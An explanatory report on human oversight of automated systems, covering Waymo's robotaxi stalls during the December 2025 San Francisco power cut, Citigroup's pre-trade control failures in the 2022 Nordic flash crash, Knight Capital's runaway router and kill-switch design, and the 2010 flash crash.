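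At about one in the afternoon on 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

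The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026). This is more than the number of cars in the fleet, so some may have stalled more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Stopping in uncertain situations is usually safe for a car's passengers, but hundreds of stopped cars can seriously harm people waiting for help elsewhere.

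A shortage of agents may not be the whole explanation. Even if each of the 7,000 signals had triggered a request, handling them at 30 seconds each would have taken 58 hours of work, which fewer than ten people could have done in six hours. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If its staffing in December was similar, the requests must have come in sharp bursts, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or needed agents with a particular certificate. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so some questions and answers may not have got through.

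The robotaxis made the situation worse for one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some were blocking others, and that agents who help one car at a time may struggle to clear such a jam. An agent can give the right answer to the fourth car in a line, but it still can't move until someone deals with the first. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the situation looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

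Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its main remedy is to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This should reduce the number of requests, which is more reliable than finding extra agents in an emergency. However, it also removes a human check at junctions where pedestrians and other drivers may behave unpredictably. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its agents are and takes cars out of service if necessary. That seems sensible for any fleet, provided the company acts before the cars get stuck.

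Waymo apologised at a San Francisco city hearing in March 2026, but declined to give the ratio of agents to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Without this information, the city cannot estimate how long the next queue would last. The city has reason to ask because an earthquake could cut power and phone service at the same time, while every ambulance in the city is on the road.

### The crash record and its critics

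Waymo's best argument for leaving its cars unwatched is that they seldom hurt people. It told Markey that, by its own figures, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over their first 127 million driverless miles (204 million km) than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's researchers have also found its cars safer in peer-reviewed comparisons over shorter distances. NPR noted in *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) that analyses by two technology publications supported Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

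If these figures are roughly right, a person assigned to watch each car would have as little to do as the employee with forty taxis, and could rarely act in time to prevent a collision. Staff are more useful answering requests as they come in. But the record doesn't show that the cars could do without remote staff, because they had remote staff throughout those miles.

Koopman replies in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a good average can hide a bad record in rare situations. By his rough calculation, Waymo commits school-bus violations at perhaps ten times the rate of human drivers. He also argues that if the fault was new in autumn 2025, Waymo drove its earlier miles with different software, and those miles did not predict the fault. A human driver who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence.

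He describes his estimate as back-of-the-envelope, and it shouldn't carry much weight until someone has accounted for how many buses each group of drivers met. But his broader point doesn't depend on it. The Austin and Atlanta incidents injured nobody, so they added nothing to Waymo's count of injury crashes, and the delayed ambulance didn't add to it either. A crash total can justify removing the person who watches each car, but a city can't use it to judge whether agents answer correctly or whether there are enough of them.

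If a fleet prevents many serious injuries, that is a persuasive reason not to ban it, even if it does badly around buses. But it doesn't explain why Waymo had to run its cars past schools during the roughly eight hours a day that Austin asked it to avoid.

### Rules in Germany, Britain and California

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off a car's automated driving and approve manoeuvres from a distance. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must go into a minimal risk condition, propose a way forward and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The law also requires the car to refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, an ability that American companies describe as a design choice. The law might still not have prevented the Austin error, because the agent's answer implied that there was no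 rule to break.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car that may travel without a responsible person inside will need a licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This duty would clearly cover a backlog of requests for help as well as a single bad answer. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, and how demanding the duty is will depend on the licence conditions.

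California has more specific requirements for the staff. Zoox cites a state rule on training its remote staff, and Nuro says that the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. A separate state law covers how companies communicate with emergency services and keep cars away from emergency scenes. San Francisco officials said at the March hearing that Waymo's responses had been too slow, in one case by almost an hour. The state issues the permits, not the city.

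No federal standard governs remote assistance in the United States. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced a bill that would set standards for where agents work, how long signals take, what qualifications agents need and what companies must report. Location and signal delay probably had little to do with the failures in Austin. Mandatory reporting would be more useful than rules on either, especially if it covered request rates, handling times and wrong answers. A regulator could then repeat the calculation for the twelve agents with a company's real figures.

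## Limits and warnings before an order reaches the market

A trading firm can check each order before sending it to an exchange because a waiting order blocks nobody, whereas a driverless taxi that stops to wait for an answer can block an ambulance. How much these pre-trade controls prevent depends on which limits the firm sets and who can overrule them.

### What each check catches

Suppose a trader wants to buy 2,000 shares at €50 each, for a total of €100,000. The firm accepts prices within 5% of the market price, and orders of up to €250,000 and 10,000 shares. A program may send the exchange up to 20 messages a second, counting new orders, changes and cancellations. The firm may hold at most €1 million of any one share, and it checks that the client has enough credit.

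| Error | What the program tries to send | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Trader types €59 as the price | 2,000 shares at €59, worth €118,000 | Price collar |
| Trader types 8,000 as the quantity | 8,000 shares at €50, worth €400,000 | Maximum value |
| Trader adds a zero to an order for a €5 share | 20,000 shares at €5, worth €100,000 | Maximum volume |
| Program places and cancels the order 300 times a second | €100,000 each time, none of it traded | Message limit |
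| Program repeats the purchase every second | €100,000 each time | Position limit, at the eleventh order |
| Client has only €60,000 of credit left | The order as intended | Credit limit |

Each of these errors passes all the checks but one. A program that repeatedly places and cancels an order, for example, never builds up a position but can swamp an exchange's systems. Some mistakes, such as selling instead of buying, pass every check in the table.

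Firms also need overlapping checks because any one of them can fail. In May 2021 a Citigroup program in London began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff stopped the program at 14:45, after it had generated 1,066,493 orders. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks, traces the fault to a change four months earlier. Citigroup had switched off a check in one system because another system already performed it, and a software bug also switched off the checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. Monitoring staff received no alert because the disabled check was supposed to generate it.

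### Limits that are too loose or too tight

In the example, a maximum value of €250,000 stops an order with an extra zero but not one for twice the intended amount. Raising the maximum to €2 million would let the order with the extra zero through too, while lowering it to €90,000 would block the trader's correct order. Traders who lose business this way will probably press for a maximum high enough that they never hit it again.

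A limit can also become wrong as markets change, even if nobody alters it. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the share's price had moved 5% since the order arrived. Staff raised this threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely. That was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years. A loose limit causes no trouble until a bad order gets through, whereas someone complains the same day about one that is too tight. Firms could partly correct for this by giving every temporary increase an expiry date.

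### How $58 million became $444 billion

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London business to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. The bank needed to sell European shares to offset part of its own risk, and a trader set out to sell a basket worth $58 million. The tool for building such a basket in a spreadsheet was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system.

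The form had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended $58 million.

The trader did check the order's size. One field on the screen should have shown the number of units multiplied by the previous day's index price, but the data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. That looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

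At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them. The most relevant warning came from a soft block that limited the whole basket to $100 million. It gave no figure, because the software had no market data and could not calculate the basket's value, and it was at the bottom of the list.

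A final box then showed the correct total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks rejected them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| They began to trade, then the system suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
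| **Total entered** | **349** | **$444 billion** (values rounded) |

Citigroup's hard blocks worked as the bank had set them, but they applied to each share separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. A basket of 349 orders just under $2 billion each would have passed the value limit with a total of nearly $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013, but the bank had never introduced it in London. The bank also had a hard block in London on orders for more than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but did not apply it to orders sent through a trading algorithm. The FCA found that either of these blocks would have stopped the entire basket.

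The choice of algorithm probably prevented a much larger loss. The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day in proportion to normal trading volume. When the trader cancelled the orders, Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion of shares sent to the algorithm, and it lost $48 million.

Within five minutes of the first sales, the index that the trader was selling fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Malay Mail (2024) reported that Citigroup had caused a sharp fall in European stocks, while the regulators say only that the sales coincided with one. A coincidence is hard to believe because the index that fell was the one in the trader's basket, though the regulators' cautious wording suits a legal document. The episode became known as the Nordic flash crash, although Citigroup's orders traded in 13 countries, only four of them Nordic.

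### Fourteen minutes of selling

The algorithm ran for almost 14 minutes. If it traded at a steady pace, it would have passed the intended $58 million after about 34 seconds, so monitoring staff had very little time to prevent any harm, though they had several minutes to reduce it.

The team that normally monitored these orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error. The bank had been trying to fill a vacancy in that monitoring role for a year. Within six seconds of the orders arriving, the covering desk received 284 on-screen alerts about orders over $25 million, visibly linked to a single trader, but nobody passed them on. As the market dropped, the desk's staff phoned around the bank and searched the newswires for an explanation.

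A separate risk team monitored trading, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. It received no answer and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 09:07 while using the bank's risk system to check a junior colleague's booking. The system should have shown an exposure of a little over $1 billion that would gain value if shares rose. Instead it showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, which was growing fast. The trader went back to the order, saw what had happened and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10:30. The trader noticed the problem because the risk system displayed the bank's whole position as one number, and the trader knew what that number should have been.

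The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, after a 30% reduction for settling early. The Bank of England puts the total at £61.6 million, more than Citigroup lost on the trade. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA's fine also covered four years of earlier control weaknesses that its supervisors and Citigroup's own reviewers had repeatedly raised.

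### When an override is a judgement

Soft blocks exist because traders sometimes know things that a check cannot account for. Suppose trading in a share has multiplied after a takeover announcement, and a client confirms by phone that it wants to sell an unusually large holding. A warning based on last month's trading volume will go off, and the trader will be right to override it. Here the trader has read the warning, understands why it appeared and can give a reason for going ahead.

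When most warnings are false, traders start to override them by reflex, a problem called alert fatigue. Suppose a desk gets 40 warnings a day and one a month points to a real mistake. Over 20 working days, a trader who clicks through all 800 without reading them will be right 799 times. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take 20 minutes a day, and on most days the trader would find no mistake. Traders can therefore easily get into the habit of clicking through, and a trader with that habit will also click through the warning about the real mistake.

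Citigroup had evidence of the habit 18 months before the crash. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed the same kind of warning box and sent a $12.5 million basket to the market. The box had correctly warned that the orders would carry price limits, which the trader had not intended. The limits slowed the trades, and the bank made a small loss. The trader explained that the box came up often because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020 the bank's internal auditors had reported that nobody in the desk's region checked whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Without such checks, the bank probably could not tell how often its traders overrode correct warnings.

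These cases suggest that the habit exists, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is. The best measurements of how people respond to frequent warnings come from the Tesla drivers described earlier, who learned within a month to clear warnings faster while looking at the road less. A trader who clicks "override" out of habit responds similarly, but unlike a driver, a trader may profit from ignoring a warning, which limits the comparison.

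The FCA rightly criticised the design of Citigroup's warning box, but the layout doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the trader also clicked through the final confirmation, which was short and gave the correct value. Fewer and clearer warnings would help traders take such a box seriously. A firm could also require traders to type in the total value they intend, without displaying it first. In May 2022 the trader would presumably have entered 58 million dollars, and the software could have rejected the basket because it was worth $196 billion. The firm would need to ask for the value rather than the number of units, because a trader retyping the units would have entered 58 million again and confirmed the mistake.

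People can also do harm by working around a correct block. In May 2018 Citigroup needed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million. The monitoring desk saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part in time for the closing auction. It found the alert about the sale only after the auction had closed. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without selling any, which pushed up the price, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The desk's software listed alerts without ranking them by size or showing that the two orders belonged together.

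### American and European rules

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the main American rule on pre-trade controls. It applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers use their connection. FINRA's *Market Access*, a guide from the brokerage industry's own regulator, explains that these firms must protect other market participants and the financial system as well as their own finances.

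The corresponding EU rule is Article 15 of RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II. The table compares it with the American rule, as it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011).

| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Brokers and dealers with market access | Investment firms that use algorithmic trading |
| Single orders | Limits on price and size | Price collars, maximum value and maximum volume |
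| Repeated orders | Limits over a short period, and a check for duplicates | Message limits, and throttles on repeated execution |
| Financial risk | Credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits |
| Yearly review | Review of the controls, which the chief executive certifies | Self-assessment under a separate article, which senior management approves |

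The American rule requires a broker to keep direct and exclusive control of its financial checks. The broker may assign some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer, for example because that customer knows more about who is behind the order, but the broker remains responsible for those checks.

Neither rule gives a figure for the largest acceptable order. This is reasonable, because a sale that is routine for a large bank could ruin a small firm. But a firm can have every required type of limit and set some of them too high to be useful. A regulator may not question the numbers until an error exposes them. Citigroup's $2 billion limit on each share was a hard block, but the FCA concluded after the crash that it was too high to be effective.

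### Who owns the limits

According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, the Nordic flash crash led ESMA and national regulators to examine firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that firms ran them differently and not always robustly. In February 2026 ESMA responded with non-binding guidance on what national supervisors should look for.

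According to this guidance, firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, while soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended. Where possible, firms should write the hard limits into the algorithm. Article 15 allows for cases in which a firm still wants to send an order that its controls have stopped, and ESMA expects firms to have a written procedure for such cases.

Trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together, with help from the IT department. Traders know what the business needs, but tight limits also restrict their own work every day. ESMA prefers that the same group set soft blocks, though it accepts that a firm may leave these to trained traders. An independent risk function must also monitor trading, and ESMA specifies that neither the head of a trading desk nor an IT department is independent enough to do this. Firms that buy their trading software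 remain responsible for its limits and should not let the supplier set them.

Citigroup's experience supports dividing ownership in this way. Between January 2020 and February 2021, its derivatives traders made about 985 unapproved changes to the maximum value in a system that sends price quotes to clients. Only 31 were increases. The traders did not know they needed approval and may have had good reasons for most of the changes, but nobody outside the desk had examined them.

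ESMA also wants firms to count how often each control is triggered and use the counts when they review their limits. The counts would show, for example, that a soft block goes off 40 times a day, or that a hard block has never gone off, in which case the firm could check that it works. To detect alert fatigue, a firm would also have to record how long traders looked at each warning and how many of the orders they let through turned out to be mistakes.

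Within two weeks of the crash, Citigroup cut the hard block for each stock to $250 million, added one of $4 billion for a whole basket and extended the 95% limit to orders that go through its algorithms. These limits would easily have stopped the basket of May 2022, but a $58 million basket entered 30 times too large would probably pass all three. It would be worth $1.74 billion, more than Citigroup actually sold that morning, with an average of only $5 million in each stock.

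A much lower limit on baskets would stop this error, but it would also interfere with legitimate trades. The client's order that morning gave Citigroup an exposure of more than $1 billion, which the bank had good reason to hedge quickly. When a mistake is large enough to trigger a soft warning but too small to be blocked, the bank still depends on the trader to read the warning, or on someone to notice the sales and cancel the rest of the order.

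## Stopping a trading algorithm that has gone wrong

Citigroup's trader took about three and a half minutes to cancel the sales after noticing a suspicious number on a screen, even though the trader had entered the order and knew where to look. Someone who sees only that the firm's positions are growing has to find the program responsible, get permission to stop it and then deal with whatever it has bought or sold.

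### From the alert to the leftover position

An intervention usually begins with an alert. Article 16 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and the firm's independent risk function to monitor it in real time whenever it is sending orders. Their software must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

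The five-second deadline applies to the software. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", for which the regulation gives no figure. The looping program described earlier used up its firm's €5 million limit in five seconds, so an alert that met the deadline could still come after the limit was used up.

Staff then have to find the faulty algorithm, which is hard if several algorithms trade the same share. If they can't tell which algorithm sent an order, they can only stop everything or keep searching. Article 12 therefore requires firms to be able to trace every order at an exchange to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind it.

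Next, someone with authority decides how much trading to stop, which might be one program's trading in one share, all of that program's trading, or all of the firm's. Exchanges, brokers and regulators must be able to reach the monitoring staff at any time. Firms must also periodically test how their decision-makers would reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

Article 12 also requires a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at any or all exchanges. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the regulator ESMA, explains that firms may combine several switches with written procedures instead of building a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, at once.

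A program that is still running can replace cancelled orders within milliseconds, so the firm also has to switch it off or block its route to the exchange. Article 12 covers only cancellation, but Article 14 requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

Once the orders are gone, the firm still holds whatever the program bought. Suppose the looping program has left it with €47.5 million of one share. Selling everything immediately might push the price down by 2% and cost €950,000. Selling over a day might cost a tenth of that, but if bad news cuts the price by 3% before the firm starts selling, it loses about €1.4 million. The choice depends on the share, the news and how much risk the firm can bear, so a person usually has to make it.

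### What each switch can reach

*Best Practices for Exchange Risk Controls*, by the futures industry trade association FIA, includes kill switches among its controls for traders, brokers and exchanges. The switches differ in how much trading they stop.

| Where the switch is | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | One program's orders | The firm's other programs |
| Trading firm | All the firm's orders | Orders from any system the switch doesn't reach |
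| Broker | A client's orders through that broker | The client's orders through other brokers |
| Exchange | A firm's orders on that exchange | The firm's orders on other exchanges |

Under RTS 6, a broker that lets clients trade through its connection must be able to stop their orders and suspend their access. An exchange's kill switch is most useful when a firm has lost control of its own systems. Some exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels a firm's waiting orders if its connection drops. Without this feature, a firm that disconnects a faulty program may leave orders in the market that it can no longer cancel.

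Pressing a kill switch can increase a firm's risk. Suppose a program buys €10 million of shares and is about to sell €10 million of futures on the same shares, so that a gain on one would offset a loss on the other. If someone presses the switch between the two steps, the firm holds the shares without the hedge, and a 2% fall in their price costs it €200,000. A firm-wide switch can do this to every hedged strategy, including those that were working properly.

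A more selective switch would block orders that add risk and allow those that reduce it. This works only if the firm's record of its positions is correct, and that record may be part of what has gone wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million because of a software function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

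Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg were started after that, it would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

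In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Knight's new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had previously switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. Starting on 27 July, it installed the new code on a few servers a day, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

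Orders for trading before the market opened began to go through SMARS at about 8:01 on the morning of the launch. From then until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. Staff had almost an hour and a half to prevent the losses, far longer than at any later stage, but the wording would have meant little to anyone who didn't remember a function last used in 2003.

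When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up when the market opened. The positions appeared in the "33 Account", which held trades that the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged during heavy trading, which made its reports inaccurate.

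Knight had no procedure for handling such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which allowed incoming orders to start Power Peg on those servers too. Removing the code would have made sense if it had been faulty.

| Result of about 45 minutes of trading | |
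|---|---|
| Customer orders that started the fault | 212 |
| Trades | Over 4 million |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million, in 154 stocks |
| Unwanted shares bought | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Shares sold short, which Knight had to buy back | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Eventual loss | Over $460 million |

Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

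Knight's staff could have stopped Power Peg by disconnecting SMARS as soon as they saw positions that nobody could explain, and then looked for the cause. The SEC concluded that the technology team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5.

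### How soon a cutoff would have acted

Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight's losses were:

**$460 million ÷ 2,700 seconds = about $170,000 a second.**

At that rate, an automatic cutoff at a loss of $10 million would have acted after about 59 seconds. Knight would still have held roughly $145 million of unwanted positions, a small fraction of what it ended up with.

This calculation assumes a constant loss rate, which is unlikely. The losses probably grew faster after the attempted fix, so the early rate may have been below average. If it was a quarter of the average, the cutoff would have taken about four minutes.

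A trigger based on losses can also act too late. A program that buys heavily pushes the price up, so the shares it already holds appear to gain value. Much of the loss may become visible only when the program stops and the price falls back, or when the firm sells. Position size measures this kind of fault more directly. The table shows when Knight would have reached various cutoffs if its losses and positions had grown evenly. The gross position adds purchases and short sales, while the net position subtracts one from the other.

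| Cutoff | Time until it acts |
|---|---|
| Gross position of $2 million | 0.8 seconds |
| Gross position of $100 million | 41 seconds |
| Loss of $10 million | 59 seconds |
| Net position of $100 million | Almost 13 minutes |

Knight's net exposure grew slowly because its purchases and short sales largely cancelled out. A risk manager watching only that figure would have seen about $350 million at the end, when the gross position was $6.65 billion.

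Knight had a gross limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, but it had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. SMARS therefore kept trading after the account exceeded the limit.

Knight had built automatic stops into other systems. In October 2011, after a disaster-recovery test, one of its desks kept using test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Among other changes, Knight made that system stop quoting after making a trade. By the time of the SEC's order, some strategies in one of its trading groups also shut down automatically if they exceeded a loss limit. SMARS had no such protection on 1 August 2012. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier errors too narrowly, fixing each specific problem without considering whether other systems could fail in a similar way.

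### Who may press the switch

RTS 6 does not reserve the kill switch for any particular job, but it requires compliance staff to have direct access to it or constant contact with someone who does. The trader in charge usually understands the program best, but may delay stopping it in the hope that a losing position will recover. Risk staff have less reason to delay, though they may find it harder to tell a fault from an unusual strategy. It makes sense to give both the trader and risk staff access.

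If a firm uses another company's algorithm, ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. The firm could lose millions while waiting for permission.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Most kept complete inventories of their algorithms, but some inventories did not specify who was approved to operate each one. Some firms also had not defined and documented who was responsible for the controls on orders and trades. The published findings don't discuss kill switches directly, but a firm that hasn't recorded who may run an algorithm will probably also take longer to find out who has the authority to stop it.

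### Why people wait

People have understandable reasons to hesitate before stopping a trading program. Stopping it interrupts customers' orders at once and may leave the firm unhedged, while the loss it prevents never appears in the accounts. If the alarm turns out to be false, everyone knows who stopped the program. Someone who spends another minute investigating looks careful, even if the firm loses a lot of money in that minute.

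SMARS normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have disrupted a lot of business on the first day of a new programme. The SEC did not establish whether this made anyone hesitate, and Knight's lack of a procedure could explain the delay by itself.

A simple calculation shows how little certainty a person should need. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $500,000, and a minute's investigation would settle whether the fault is real. At Knight's average loss rate, waiting that minute costs about $10.2 million if it is. If *p* is the probability of a real fault, stopping immediately is cheaper on average when:

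**p × $10.2 million > (1 − p) × $500,000.**

This holds whenever *p* is above about 5%, so a trader who is 90% sure the alarm is false should still stop the program. Few people would do so by instinct, which is a good reason to set the threshold in advance.

RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy on using the kill switch and to train staff in their emergency arrangements. A useful policy would set specific thresholds, such as the size of an unexplained position, at which staff must stop a program before investigating. It would also protect anyone who stops a program in good faith. Firms could let many people stop a program but only a few restart it, because restarting a faulty program can cost far more than leaving a working one off for ten minutes.

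### Testing the switch and the people

Each year, firms must review and test their emergency arrangements and check that the kill switch and other controls can cope with heavy trading, including twice the highest number of messages in the previous six months. The heavy-trading check is particularly useful because a runaway program may flood the systems that staff need to stop it. Knight's monitoring tool slowed down under these conditions. ESMA also advises firms to consider retesting after they change how a kill switch works.

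The yearly stress tests must not affect live trading systems, so a firm could pass them without finding out that its live kill switch no longer reaches one of its exchanges. The firm could check this by placing a few small orders at prices where they are very unlikely to trade, then cancelling them with the switch.

Testing the software also doesn't show whether people will use it. In an unannounced drill, a firm could show staff a growing position with no obvious cause and time how long they take to stop the simulated program. At Knight's average rate of loss, a team that stopped the program in five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. If staff spent most of that time finding someone with the authority to stop it, a faster switch would make little difference.

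### Automatic triggers and false stops

An automatic trigger avoids the delay when a person hesitates or has to find the right phone number. RTS 6 requires a trading system to switch off automatically once a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff switches it on again. For the checks that firms run after trades, the regulation allows other responses, such as adjusting the algorithm.

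The main objection to wider use of automatic triggers is that they can stop a program that is working as intended. Losses and positions often grow quickly when prices move for real reasons, and a cutoff then may leave the firm unhedged when it most needs a hedge. A trader might know that a gain in another system offsets the loss on one screen, but a simple trigger would count only the loss. If many firms' cutoffs acted at once, they could also remove buyers and sellers from a market that already had too few.

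Suppose a $10 million cutoff causes ten false stops a year, and each costs $500,000, for a total of $5 million a year. The same cutoff would have saved Knight about $450 million, enough to pay for 90 years of false stops. It looks worthwhile for a large broker with weak controls. A small firm that could never lose more than $20 million might reasonably reject it or choose a cutoff that causes fewer false stops.

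The cost of false stops depends heavily on what the trigger measures. Either a software fault or a bad day in the market can trip a loss limit. A better trigger for SMARS would have been the check described earlier, which compares child orders with their parent order and which the SEC found missing. A router should not buy 50,000 shares for a customer who ordered 500, however volatile the market is. This check should cause very few false stops, and it would have caught Power Peg soon after the first orders were complete.

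This kind of check belongs close to the program, where the software still has a record of the original order. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) recommends local pre-trade controls as the main protection against unintended trading caused by system failures and errors. But comparing trades with the customer's order won't catch a program that trades the right quantity using wrong price data. Firms still need cutoffs on losses and positions for faults nobody anticipated, and can set them high enough that normal trading rarely reaches them.

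A firm could also set a lower threshold at which the program pauses until a person confirms that its behaviour is intended. This lets the firm use human knowledge without relying on a quick reaction for its safety. Traders might start to confirm by reflex, as they do with soft blocks, so the firm would still need a higher cutoff that they cannot override.

People would then do most of their work after the program has stopped, when they have more time. They would look for the fault, decide how to dispose of the unwanted shares and approve the restart. If SMARS had shut itself down in the first minute, Knight's technicians could have spent the rest of the morning looking for the server they had missed.

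## Automatic halts across a whole market

Knight's staff could have ended their trouble by disconnecting one router, because one firm's program was causing it. Harm can also arise when every program works as intended. Suppose ten funds hold the same share. The first fund's program sells if the price falls by 1%, the second's if it falls by 2%, and so on up to 10%. Each sale pushes the price down by another 1%. If minor news knocks 1% off the price, the first fund sells, which triggers the second, and so on until the price is 11% lower.

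Staff at each fund see only their own sale, which follows a sensible rule for cutting losses. Any of them could stop the chain of sales by refusing to sell, but they can't see the other nine rules, and a fund that holds on while the rest sell takes the full loss. Kill switches inside firms can make the fall worse if they stop programs that were buying, but an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once.

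### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the best-known case is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. By the afternoon of May 6, the main US share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

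At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast this made it sell.

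This design is weak because volume doesn't measure how many people want to buy. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If trading firms then double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, it sells 18,000, although no new buyer has arrived. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and seldom hold much, did roughly this. In 14 seconds just before the low point, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

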